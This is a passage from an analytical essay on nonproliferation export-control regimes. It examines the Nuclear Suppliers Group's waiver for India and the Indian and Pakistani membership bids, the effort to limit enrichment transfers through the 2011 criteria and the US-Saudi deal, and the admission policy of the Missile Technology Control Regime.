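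Two exceptions weakened the rule. Suppliers could make sales essential to the safe operation of an existing reactor, and they could honour agreements that predated the rule. Russia used both for India. It claimed that a 1988 agreement covered new power reactors, and ignored an American request to show that the agreement included a commercial contract for them. In 2001 it shipped fuel for two reactors at Tarapur on safety grounds. Nearly every other member considered these exports a violation, and Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004. Russia resumed the supply in 2006 with little opposition, because by then the United States was seeking its own exemption for India.

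### The 2008 exemption and India's promises

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. The plan required the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its full-scope safeguards requirement for India. Washington at first considered asking for a waiver based on specific criteria, but the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell nuclear equipment to India, eventually insisted on an exception for India alone. That left Pakistan and Israel without a set of conditions they could meet to obtain the same treatment.

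Several members resisted, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. The group reached consensus in September 2008 after heavy American pressure and a public statement by India's foreign minister that repeated the country's commitment not to test. India's undertakings, which the IAEA circular summarises, were to:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards
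- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access
- support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing
- strengthen its export controls and follow the group's guidelines
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- work towards a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons

In return, members could sell India nuclear and dual-use items for its safeguarded civilian facilities.

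India gave up less than this list suggests. It had observed a test moratorium since 1998, and the treaty on weapons material still does not exist. India chose which reactors to call civilian. Of the 22 power reactors it then had in operation or under construction, it put 14 under safeguards by 2014 and kept the others, along with its weapons facilities, outside. It accepted no limit on the number of weapons it could make. Reitmann reports complaints that the civilian and military sides remain entangled, with nuclear material passing between them.

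The enforcement terms are also weak. Members report their sales to India and consult regularly, and they may call a meeting if a problem arises. The 2008 decision does not automatically end trade if India tests another nuclear weapon. Governments with reactor and fuel contracts would have to act against their own commercial interests to cut India off.

### The applications of 2016

President Obama announced American support for Indian membership in 2010, and the group began to discuss it the following year. India applied on 12 May 2016, three days after its adherence letter. Pakistan applied a week later, one day after its own letter. The timing suggests that Pakistan feared India would join first and then veto Pakistan's application.

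Obama wanted a decision before leaving office in January 2017. At their June 2016 meeting in Seoul, members agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part. Hibbs thinks American lobbying may have overcome nearly all opposition from members other than China by the end of 2016, but China became more firmly opposed.

China's stated reasons had changed over the previous decade. When members debated the 2008 exemption, China asked for "non-discrimination", which many took to mean similar treatment for Pakistan. By 2015 it was saying it would not help India join the Nuclear Suppliers Group while the United States kept China out of the missile regime. It then said India must first join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which India will not do. This condition would also exclude Pakistan, and many members concluded that China did not seriously expect to get its ally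 admitted.

Some members and senior Indian diplomats attribute China's objection to rivalry with India. One participant told Hibbs that India would use membership to support its case for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which China opposes. India also hopes to sell nuclear equipment in markets where Chinese companies compete. These motives are plausible, but they do not make the treaty argument wrong. Smaller countries with no such rivalry had raised similar doubts in 2008.

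### The draft commitments

Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA and now the agency's head, had recently chaired the group. In December 2016 he circulated a draft compromise with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. An applicant would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, and put them under safeguards and an Additional Protocol. It would keep imported items out of unsafeguarded facilities, refrain from nuclear tests, explain its policy on the test-ban treaty, and support wider nonproliferation efforts. It would also agree not to block a consensus to admit another state outside the NPT.

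The last commitment addressed the order of admission. If India entered first, the consensus rule would allow it to keep Pakistan out permanently. Hibbs reports that Grossi obtained India's agreement in principle not to do so. This promise would have been difficult to enforce, because India could have objected on other grounds or persuaded a friendly member to object on its behalf.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association criticised the draft for requiring too little and leaving too much open to interpretation. India could claim to have met most of the commitments already, since they closely followed its 2008 promises. Pakistan had no Additional Protocol and would have had more to do. Like the IAEA's rule on regional seats in 1956, the draft was a general rule that fit India's circumstances. Unlike in 1956, members in 2016 could see this, and some objected.

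Hibbs had proposed a more demanding approach earlier that year. Members would set a benchmark for each factor that a candidate could not meet in the usual way, and invite the candidate to make commitments of equivalent value. If members could not agree on any equivalent for NPT membership, membership would in practice be a requirement, and they should say so. A published rule of this kind would also make it harder for powerful countries to decide the matter by pressuring individual members.

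### Where the applications stand in 2026

Neither country has been able to join. In August 2022 the group's chair told an NPT conference that members were still considering the participation of states outside the treaty. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered at the next conference in May 2026, describes four years of work, including updates to the control lists and a seminar for African governments, but does not mention either application. India and Pakistan remain on the group's list of adherents, along with Israel, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

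India continues to gain endorsements. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership in a joint statement during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in mid-2026 (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). Another endorsement makes little difference while China can still block a decision.

The waiver gives India much of what it wanted from membership. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) reports that Australia agreed in July 2026 to sell India uranium, following a nuclear cooperation agreement the two governments signed in 2014. India did not need to join the group to make the purchase, but the waiver did not open every market at once, because India's position outside the NPT has long made uranium exporters cautious.

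India applied for membership even though the waiver nearly guaranteed its supply, so it evidently also wanted some combination of status, help for its exporters, and a vote on the rules it has promised to follow. Wanting a vote is reasonable, because members can tighten the guidelines without India's consent.

### Treaty members only, or every significant supplier?

Those who want to reserve membership for NPT parties argue that the group works because its members share obligations. The treaty is legally binding, and a party that cheats faces consequences that an outsider does not. It also rests on a bargain with 185 non-nuclear-weapon states, which agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. If the suppliers gave a nuclear-armed outsider a vote on the rules those states must follow, the states might reasonably ask what they had gained from their restraint. Opponents of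 admission add that India already follows the guidelines and that a 49th veto would make decisions even harder to reach.

Supporters of admitting India and Pakistan argue from the purpose of export controls. A nuclear-armed state with enrichment or reprocessing plants can do great damage as an exporter whether or not it has signed the NPT, as the Khan network showed. The suppliers created their group in 1975 because a treaty-based committee had left out France, an important exporter. Supporters think members should want India and Pakistan in the group for the same reason.

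In 2016, India's foreign ministry emphasized that France had taken part in the group for 17 years without joining the NPT. India argued that respect for safeguards and export controls should matter more than signing the treaty. Chinese officials replied that France was a founder, so the group had never had to decide whether to admit it. This is correct but rather narrow, because the group did admit Argentina and Brazil while they were outside the NPT. Their entry is a better precedent than France's, but it does not help India much because both had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material and facilities.

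Wang Qun, who led the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, argued in 2016 that NPT membership was a pillar of the system and that exceptions would cause the system to collapse. China later suggested that members first agree on a formula for all states outside the treaty and then consider individual applicants. The suggestion has some merit because it would avoid another exception for a single country, but it also allows China to delay indefinitely, since members must adopt the formula by consensus.

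Pakistan wants the same criteria to apply to both countries, preferably at the same time. Its officials fear that membership would give India a permanent veto. The Pakistani scholar Mansoor Ahmed has criticised the existing waiver because it lets India fuel its civilian reactors with imported uranium and keep its own for weapons. Supporters of Pakistan's bid point out that it has rebuilt its export controls since the Khan affair. Reitmann notes that members still worry about Pakistan's proliferation record and about the principle of admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT.

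Nonproliferation specialists disagree about whether to admit states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At workshops that the Carnegie Endowment held for member governments, some participants opposed any such admission on principle. Others wanted to offer membership in exchange for concessions that would make a lasting contribution to security. Critics of the waiver have asked India to stop making weapons material or to sign the test-ban treaty. India is unlikely to do either in exchange for membership, because it already has the main commercial benefits.

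A state can follow the guidelines without joining the group, as Israel has officially done since 2004, and this weakens the case for including every supplier. Membership would add intelligence exchanges and consultation over refused sales, which would matter if India or Pakistan became a large exporter. Neither is one yet, so the group would gain little immediately, while the extra veto would be permanent. Associate status with information-sharing but no vote would meet much of the practical need, though it would probably disappoint India.

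### Effects on Indian and Pakistani export controls

Both countries have much stronger export controls than they did when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India passed a law in 2005 that controls transfers related to weapons of mass destruction, and brought its control lists closer to those of the supplier regimes. Pakistan adopted an export control law in September 2004, set up a specialised licensing body in 2007 and has updated its lists several times since.

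The timing suggests that the prospect of membership played only a limited part in the two laws. Pakistan passed its law five months after Resolution 1540. Khan had also confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan was under strong pressure to show that it could prevent a recurrence. India passed its law two months before the joint announcement with Washington, so the law may have helped prepare for the nuclear deal. But India had not yet applied to join the group.

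The adherence letters of May 2016 are better evidence that the prospect of entry affected behaviour. Resolution 1540 did not require India or Pakistan to follow the group's guidelines, and both sent their letters within days of applying to join. However, India had already promised in 2008 to adhere, in exchange for the waiver, so only Pakistan's letter was a new commitment. It required little of Pakistan, since the group does not verify compliance and Pakistan had few nuclear exports to restrict.

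The order of rewards also matters. The suppliers gave India access to nuclear trade in 2008 and left membership for later. This waiver reduced the gain from membership (B in the model set out earlier), so the suppliers lost much of their influence over what India would do to join. They kept this influence over Pakistan but could not use it, because they never offered Pakistan a believable route to admission.

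### China's reactor sales to Pakistan

China's case helps test whether admission changes a supplier's behavior. China introduced nuclear export regulations in the 1990s, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) notes, and joined the group on 27 May 2004. By then it had sold Pakistan two power reactors for a site at Chashma, signing the contract for the second only weeks before joining. China seems to have concluded the sale before the group's restrictions applied to it, much as it and France finished their nuclear tests before the test ban.

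When it joined, China told the other members that it would continue to fuel those two reactors, but it did not mention plans to sell more. According to Hibbs, Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China planned to export more reactors but would announce them only after the US-India agreement was in place. In 2010 China disclosed that it would supply Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States formally disputed this, and China never produced evidence of a prior commercial contract.

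Members eventually stopped pursuing the matter. China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth unit at Chashma started at the end of 2024. All are under IAEA safeguards, so they are not a direct source of plutonium for weapons. But Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards and has no waiver, so the sales are hard to reconcile with the rule China agreed to apply in 2004.

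Membership failed to prevent the sales because the group cannot punish a member, and any formal decision against China would need China's agreement. Admission did oblige China to disclose its exports and offer a justification, which an outside supplier would not have had to do. This is a real benefit, but a small one, because the other members do not have to accept the justification for the exports to go ahead.

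The Indian waiver made China's nuclear sales to Pakistan easier to defend politically, but whether it caused them is less certain. China had supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme for years, and Russia had already used the same kind of argument to sell reactors to India. The waiver did weaken the American position, because the United States had just persuaded the group to exempt its partner India from the condition it wanted China to observe.

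### Did the exemption reward India for building weapons?

South Africa had to dismantle its weapons, and Argentina and Brazil had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, before they could trade normally. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver gave India similar access to fuel and reactors while it continued to make weapons. The waiver also made weapons production easier if imported fuel allowed India to reserve its own scarce uranium for military use. This was a practical concern because India was short of uranium in 2008 and its power reactors were running at about half their capacity.

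But India did not build its weapons to qualify for the waiver. The suppliers' group did not exist when India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and when it tested again in 1998, the trade rules strongly discouraged building weapons. India accepted three decades of restrictions to keep its programme. Its weapons also cannot fully explain the waiver, since Pakistan and Israel had them too and received no exemption. India also had a large economy, a growing market for reactors, a cleaner export record than Pakistan's, and value to the United States as a counterweight to China.

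A government considering a bomb after 2008 would therefore have learned little about how to qualify, since testing a nuclear device would not give it India's size or strategic importance. It might still have learned that a sufficiently important country can outlast the penalties. That would lower the expected cost of building, K in the model, without raising the chance of admission. There is no good evidence that any state has started a weapons programme for this reason. North Korea tested in 2006, before the suppliers granted the waiver, and Iran's enrichment programme began even earlier.

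Non-nuclear-weapon states have the stronger complaint, and several objected to India's exemption at NPT conferences in 2010 and 2015. They had accepted full-scope safeguards partly on the understanding that these were a condition of nuclear trade. The suppliers endorsed that principle at the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, but in 2008 they waived it for India, which had never joined the treaty.

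## The attempt to limit uranium enrichment to states that already had it

A country that accepts full-scope safeguards can still own plants capable of making bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The NPT forbids neither process. A party could build both kinds of plant under inspection and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

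In 2004 the United States proposed that suppliers stop selling uranium enrichment technology to any country that did not already have it. Almost every other supplier objected, and by 2008 the United States had settled for a list of conditions on such sales. Several governments responded by insisting on their right to enrich uranium, but it is hard to find one that built an enrichment plant because of the proposal.

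### The 2004 proposal

In the mid-1970s a few exporters negotiated to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, none of which had a commercial need for it. American pressure then led France and West Germany to stop exporting reprocessing plants (McGoldrick 2011, *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*). The suppliers' 1978 guidelines called for members to "exercise restraint" in such sales, and they mostly did. After that, members willingly transferred the technology in very few cases, and most of the buyers already had it (Hibbs 2011, *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*).

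On 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, President George W. Bush proposed closing what he called a loophole in the NPT (*Remarks at the National Defense University*, 2004). Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would apply a capability test, refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants. The leading exporters would also guarantee reactor fuel at a reasonable cost to countries that met a renunciation test by giving up both processes.

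The speech did not define "full-scale". Lucas pointed out in *The Bush Proposals* that this left the position of countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa unclear, since they had parts of the fuel cycle. The speech also gave no cut-off date, unlike the NPT. Bush's ban would begin only when the other suppliers agreed to it, so a government might hope to finish a plant first. And because the ban covered only sales, a country that developed its own centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, would break no rule and could then claim to be an existing holder. On paper, this gave governments a strong incentive to build enrichment plants in order to qualify.

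The ban was also poorly suited to the problem that prompted it. Khan's network sold technology that Pakistan had stolen from Dutch and German programmes, and Pakistan was outside the group. Since members already rarely sold enrichment plants to newcomers, a formal ban would have changed their exports very little. Its most visible effect would have been to permanently divide countries by whether they could be trusted with enrichment.

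### Suppliers and users in the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

Two years later the Bush administration built the same division into its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The US Department of Energy proposed a service that would supply and later recycle fuel for countries that promised not to develop enrichment or recycling technology themselves. President Bush's 2007 budget included $250 million to begin the work. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described "fuel supplier nations", which would run both reactors and fuel plants, and "user nations", which would run only reactors.

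The offer to take back used fuel was potentially valuable because no country had opened a permanent repository for it, and small countries have particular trouble finding a site their voters will accept. McGoldrick thought such a service could persuade many governments to give up enrichment and reprocessing. But the United States had nowhere to put other countries' waste, and as of 2011 only Russia had offered to take any back.

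The United States was also asking other countries to renounce reprocessing, which it planned to resume after avoiding it for nearly three decades. Critics in Congress argued that new American plants would encourage other countries to build their own. Pomper reported in *Bush Nuclear Fuel-Cycle Program Suffers Blows* that a National Research Council panel advised the government in October 2007 not to go ahead with commercial-scale facilities.

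Canada, then the world's largest uranium producer, at first stayed out of the partnership. Canadians worried that it would oblige them to accept foreign nuclear waste or limit their freedom to enrich their own uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Failure of GNEP strategy* questioned why Canada or Australia would agree to keep selling raw material when it might move into a more profitable stage of the business.

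South Africa declined to join in September 2007. Tseliso Maqubela, a senior energy official, said that month that the country wanted a centrifuge plant on its own territory, using technology shared by foreign partners, and would develop its own technology if it could not get theirs. Dennis Spurgeon, the American official in charge of nuclear energy, attributed the refusal partly to a misunderstanding about whether members had to give up enrichment.

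The administration had indicated that September that it would not require countries to renounce enrichment to join the partnership. Sixteen countries signed its statement of principles the same month, though Germany and Britain did not. Italy and Canada joined in November. Dropping the condition made joining easier, but membership no longer showed that a country had given anything up. The Obama administration later halted the plans for American reprocessing plants and kept the partnership as a discussion forum under a new name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

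### Objections inside the suppliers' group

The sales ban had made even less progress. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt it at their May 2004 meeting. Most preferred a French proposal that would let suppliers sell to any country that met certain nonproliferation conditions. The United States insisted on a ban until spring 2008, then accepted the French approach and asked for three more conditions. Suppliers would sell only on terms that prevented the buyer from copying the technology, would consider whether a sale might lead the buyer's neighbours to seek the technology too, and would not sell it to a country that had already promised to do without it.

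Members then spent three years negotiating over particular conditions.

| State | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A ban on copying would prevent it from improving imported centrifuges | Members limited the condition to existing technology |
| South Korea | It would be ineligible because of a 1992 promise not to enrich or reprocess | The United States dropped the condition |
| Argentina and Brazil | Buyers would need an Additional Protocol, which neither had | Members agreed to accept regional safeguards in the meantime |
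| Netherlands | Suppliers could refuse a country that had broken no rule | The final text left such judgements to each supplier |
| Turkey | Suppliers might regard its region as unstable | Members removed the reference to stability |
| South Africa | Suppliers should require only NPT membership | It accepted the revised text in June 2011 |

South Korea's objection was reasonable. It had made its promise in a joint declaration with North Korea, which then acquired both technologies. The American condition would have left South Korea worse off than if it had never made the promise.

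The Dutch position is good evidence that some governments objected on principle. The Netherlands already hosted enrichment plants run by Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners, so a ban on new entrants would have protected that business. The Dutch government still argued that every country in good standing was entitled to the technology.

Many countries outside the group agreed. Article IV of the NPT refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, argued that suppliers could not withhold a technology because they considered it sensitive. The United States replied that the article gave no specific right to enrich. The general wording supports either reading, but non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted inspections in exchange for this right and were unlikely to welcome a narrower interpretation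 36 years later.

### The 2011 criteria

The group adopted its new rule at a meeting in the Netherlands in June 2011. The Belfer Center's *Harvard's Managing the Atom Responds to Nuclear Suppliers Group Adoption* sets out the conditions. Before authorising a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology, a supplier should confirm that the buyer:

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it
- is not in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to any IAEA report before the agency's Board, and is not under Board instructions to do more to satisfy inspectors
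- follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls
- has promised the supplier not to use the technology for explosives, to keep it under safeguards permanently, and to respect limits on passing it on
- has committed itself to international standards for nuclear safety and physical security
- has full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", has other appropriate safeguards, which may include a regional system

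The last condition is deliberately vague. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency, and Brazil reads the wording to mean that it doesn't need an Additional Protocol. Some governments and IAEA officials had objected to treating this arrangement as equivalent to an Additional Protocol, because it does not give inspectors the same powers to look for undeclared sites.

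Members also deleted the requirement to judge whether a buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for enriching uranium, or whether its region was stable. They instead allowed each supplier to consider "any relevant factors". Hibbs concluded that the change made no substantive difference, since a supplier could still refuse a sale for the reasons Turkey had found offensive.

Under the resulting rule, eligibility depends on a country's conduct. Owning a plant does not help a country meet any of the conditions, so the rule removed the incentive the 2004 wording had created to build one. The rule excludes India, which had lobbied Russia, France and Germany in 2010 to delay the decision. Like the group's other rules, the criteria are not legally binding.

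### Black-box transfer

Under the guidelines, suppliers should also sell existing enrichment technology through black-box transfers, in which the buyer gets a working plant without the knowledge needed to make another. The supplier avoids handing over design and manufacturing technology "as far as practicable", and the buyer agrees to terms that prevent it from replicating the plant.

Suppliers were already providing centrifuges under black-box conditions. Urenco built a plant in the United States without transferring classified centrifuge designs, and the French company Areva used Urenco's machines in France on similar terms. Russia also supplied centrifuges to China this way. All three host countries had enriched uranium before, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the method would keep the technology from a newcomer.

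A black box also works better for some technologies than for others. An Australian process that separates uranium with lasers is hard to seal off because the operator has to tend the lasers constantly. Even with centrifuges, the host may pick up useful information from licensing documents or the declarations it must make to inspectors. The Arms Control Association (2026) points out that a host could also seize the plant after a political break with the supplier. A black box therefore reduces the chance of a secret second plant but does much less to prevent misuse of the first.

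### Declared interest and plants built

If the 2004 proposal caused states to build enrichment plants to qualify, some country without a full-scale plant should have started one, or sped up its work, after the speech. Canada and South Africa said they wanted to be able to enrich uranium. Brazil planned a plant large enough to fuel its own reactors, but its enrichment programme was already decades old.

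Few governments went beyond statements. In May 2011, seven years after the speech, McGoldrick found almost no state with specific plans to build an enrichment plant in the near future, except possibly China, which already had two commercial-scale plants. The new projects under way were mostly in France and the United States. Seven years may be too short to finish a plant, but it is long enough to choose a site and seek funding. The lack of plans is therefore fairly strong evidence that states were not racing to build plants in order to qualify.

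Iran and North Korea did expand their enrichment after 2004, but both had bought centrifuge technology from Khan before the speech, and neither could have expected suppliers to accept it as an approved holder. Iran claims that it developed enrichment because suppliers had refused to sell it technology and fuel. If so, it was hedging against unreliable supply. But Iran hid its main enrichment plant until 2002, which is hard to explain if the plant's only purpose was to make reactor fuel.

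Uranium prices may explain much of the declared interest elsewhere. The spot price rose from under $20 a pound in early 2004 to more than $130 in mid-2007. Enrichment is more valuable when uranium is expensive, because a plant can extract more of the uranium-235 from each kilogram. For typical reactor fuel, reducing the uranium-235 left in the waste from 0.3% to 0.2% saves about 18% of the natural uranium but takes about 23% more enrichment work. Mining countries could therefore see demand growing for enrichment, a business they had no share of. Many governments were also planning new reactors, which could bring more customers.

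The speech, the rise in prices and the new interest in reactors all came within a few years of each other, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Canada's bargaining position is more informative. Canada opposed the black-box condition because it wanted to upgrade imported centrifuges over time and compete in the world market, and it was still arguing for this in May 2008, six months after joining the partnership without renouncing anything. If it had mainly wanted the status of a country that enriches uranium, a black-box plant would have been enough. Commercial motives therefore fit its behaviour much better than a wish to qualify.

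South Africa's motives are harder to judge. It had uranium to sell and an earlier enrichment programme to draw on, and it consistently argued that NPT membership should be enough. Maqubela threatened to develop centrifuges at home because companies would not share theirs. This looks more like a hedge against being denied the technology than an attempt to join a club, especially as South Africa made the threat while refusing an invitation.

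A Russian offer from the same period suggests that some countries cared more about supply than about owning a plant. In September 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan opened a jointly owned enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, which gave its partners a stake without access to the technology. According to McGoldrick, this arrangement apparently persuaded Kazakhstan and Ukraine not to pursue enrichment themselves. Kazakhstan is a major uranium producer, with much the same commercial reasons to enrich as Canada.

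Declared interest in enrichment faded after 2007, but the timing does not show whether countries had been reacting to the American proposal or to uranium prices. The United States had dropped its demand for renunciation, and the price of uranium fell by more than half between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, so interest would have faded at about the same time in either case. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 then led several governments to reconsider nuclear power altogether.

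The proposal probably affected what governments were willing to promise more than what they built. A government can refuse to renounce enrichment at almost no expense, but a commercial plant costs billions of dollars and makes little economic sense for a country with only a few reactors. Once the United States had made renunciation a mark of second-class status, even governments with no plans to enrich had a reason to keep the option open.

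### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

Washington had stopped asking countries to renounce enrichment in the partnership, but it still asked them to in some bilateral deals. American companies can sell reactors abroad only under a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of US law. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates became the first country to promise in such an agreement not to enrich or reprocess. In return, the United States promised that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms. If one did, the Emirates could ask to renegotiate. Jordan refused to make the same promise, and the head of its atomic energy commission asked, "Why should we give up our rights?"

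American policy changed sharply in late 2025. After President Trump met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, on 29 October, the White House said it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, notes that Seoul had failed to get advance American consent for either activity when negotiating the two countries' 2015 agreement.

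*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reported that formal talks on carrying out the summit's agreements began in June 2026. By July the discussions on enrichment and reprocessing were moving much more slowly than expected, according to *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026). South Korea therefore has American support in principle, but not yet a plant or permission to build one.

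The agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026, is more specific. It followed more than a decade of intermittent talks in which Riyadh refused to give up enrichment or accept an Additional Protocol. It requires a two-year joint study, after which enrichment may go ahead if both governments agree in writing. Enrichment is limited to 5% at first, and to 20% if a second study supports the increase. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the second limit offers much less protection than it appears to.

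One possibility is a black-box plant that the United States would build and operate on Saudi territory. In *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Davenport (2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement. Davenport also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study's findings are unfavorable.

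A transfer on these terms would be hard to reconcile with the 2011 criteria, which the United States did more than any other country to bring about. Saudi Arabia has full-scope safeguards but no Additional Protocol. The agreement provides for extra IAEA inspections, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate, so inspectors would lack the protocol's powers to look for secret facilities elsewhere. Washington might argue that these inspections are "appropriate safeguards" under the last criterion, but that wording covers the period before a protocol comes into force, and Saudi Arabia has not agreed to one.

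The day after the signing, Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in the text. As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), although the new Congress could still make it difficult to carry out.

Saudi Arabia obtained these terms without having to build anything. It has no power reactors, and a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described its known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Its officials say they want to make fuel for domestic use and export, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also said in 2018 that the kingdom would quickly acquire a bomb if Iran did. These commercial and security motives would explain its interest in enrichment even if there were no club to join. It probably won the concession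 because the United States valued it as a partner and customer, and because it was willing to wait.

Other governments have noticed the Saudi deal. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used it to argue for the same treatment. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, contrast it with the Trump administration's insistence that Iran not enrich at all. They also warn that negotiators may relax the American position on enrichment again in their hurry to meet a May 2025 executive order, which calls for at least 19 more cooperation agreements by the end of 2028. The Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, while Saudi Arabia refused and may now get it with American help, so governments negotiating the next agreements have good reason to refuse as well.

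## The Missile Technology Control Regime: membership in exchange for giving up missiles

The United States has had more success persuading countries to give up missiles than uranium enrichment. In the 1990s it told several governments that it would support their entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime only if they abandoned their long-range missile programmes. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did so. Ukraine and South Korea held out for better terms, and India joined in 2016 without giving up its nuclear-armed missiles.

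### The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram threshold

In November 1982 President Reagan ordered US agencies to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Most countries developing such missiles relied on parts and expertise from a few industrial states, so a small group of exporters could hope to hold them back. American officials opened talks with the other G7 countries, and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

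The regime's strictest rule covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A Pentagon working group proposed both figures in June 1983. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that a new nuclear state's lightest bomb would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre where it expected such missiles, and allowed for launchers well back from the border. This account comes from Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, quoted in Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (CSIS, 2025). Alberque and Wright's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021) instead traces the range to the Soviet Scud missile, which flies about 300 km.

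The regime divides goods into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones above the threshold, along with their main subsystems, such as stages, engines and guidance sets. Members should almost always refuse to export these, and they may never export a factory for making them. Category II contains less sensitive items, many of them dual-use, such as propellants and navigation instruments, as well as missiles that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. Each government decides on these exports case by case. In 1992 and 1993 members extended the rules to chemical and biological weapons, with a strong presumption against exporting any missile they believed the buyer would use to deliver such weapons.

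The threshold is hard to apply because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. China's M-11 had a stated range of 280 km. The United States argued that it could exceed 300 km with a lighter warhead that still weighed more than 500 kg, and China accepted this way of measuring range in 1994.

Satellite launchers also belong to Category I, since they use almost the same technology as ballistic missiles. American negotiators needed about 18 months to persuade the other six governments of this (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). Because launchers were included, the embargo affected countries with civilian space programmes, and Washington could later offer them launcher technology as a reward.

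The regime's guidelines restrict exports but don't limit the missiles members can build for themselves. The requirement that new members give up missiles therefore came from American policy, which Washington could enforce because admitting a new member required consensus.

### Growth from seven members to 35

The MTCR publishes the year in which each member joined.

| Year of entry | New members | Total |
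|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, United States | 7 |
| 1990–1992 | Australia, New Zealand and 13 West European states | 22 |
| 1993 | Argentina, Hungary, Iceland | 25 |
| 1995 | Brazil, Russia, South Africa | 28 |
| 1997–1998 | Turkey, Czech Republic, Poland, Ukraine | 32 |
| 2001 | South Korea | 33 |
| 2004 | Bulgaria | 34 |
| 2016 | India | 35 |

The regime first expanded because the European Community planned to remove its internal trade barriers by the end of 1992. After that, a missile part could travel freely from a regime member such as France to a non-member such as Greece and leave Europe from there. The United States wanted every Community country in the regime before that happened. Sweden and Switzerland, which joined in the same period, had both supplied technology to Argentina's missile programme. Companies in several member states had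 supplied it too, so membership without enforcement had not been enough to stop such transfers.

### The American condition

President Clinton set out the admission policy in September 1993. According to the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the United States would support new members that accepted nonproliferation standards, enforced export controls and agreed to "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". It would not support satellite launchers in countries outside the regime, but it would consider exports to members' peaceful launch programmes case by case. Washington had previously presumed against such exports, even to members.

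A government could thus give up its military missiles and hope for help with civilian rockets. Bowen compares this to the bargain that non-nuclear-weapon states make under the NPT. Some critics warned that the regime would become a "missile supermarket", where countries joined to build bigger rockets. Their concern was reasonable because military missiles and civilian rockets use the same technology, and the regime has no inspectors.

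Membership also offered some protection from American sanctions. A 1990 law required the president to penalise companies that traded in controlled missile technology, unless a member government had authorised the export. The regime itself offered much less. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, listed the lack of a specific incentive for target states to stop developing missiles as one of the regime's weaknesses. Most of B, the gain from membership in the incentive model, therefore depended on what the United States chose to add.

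### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

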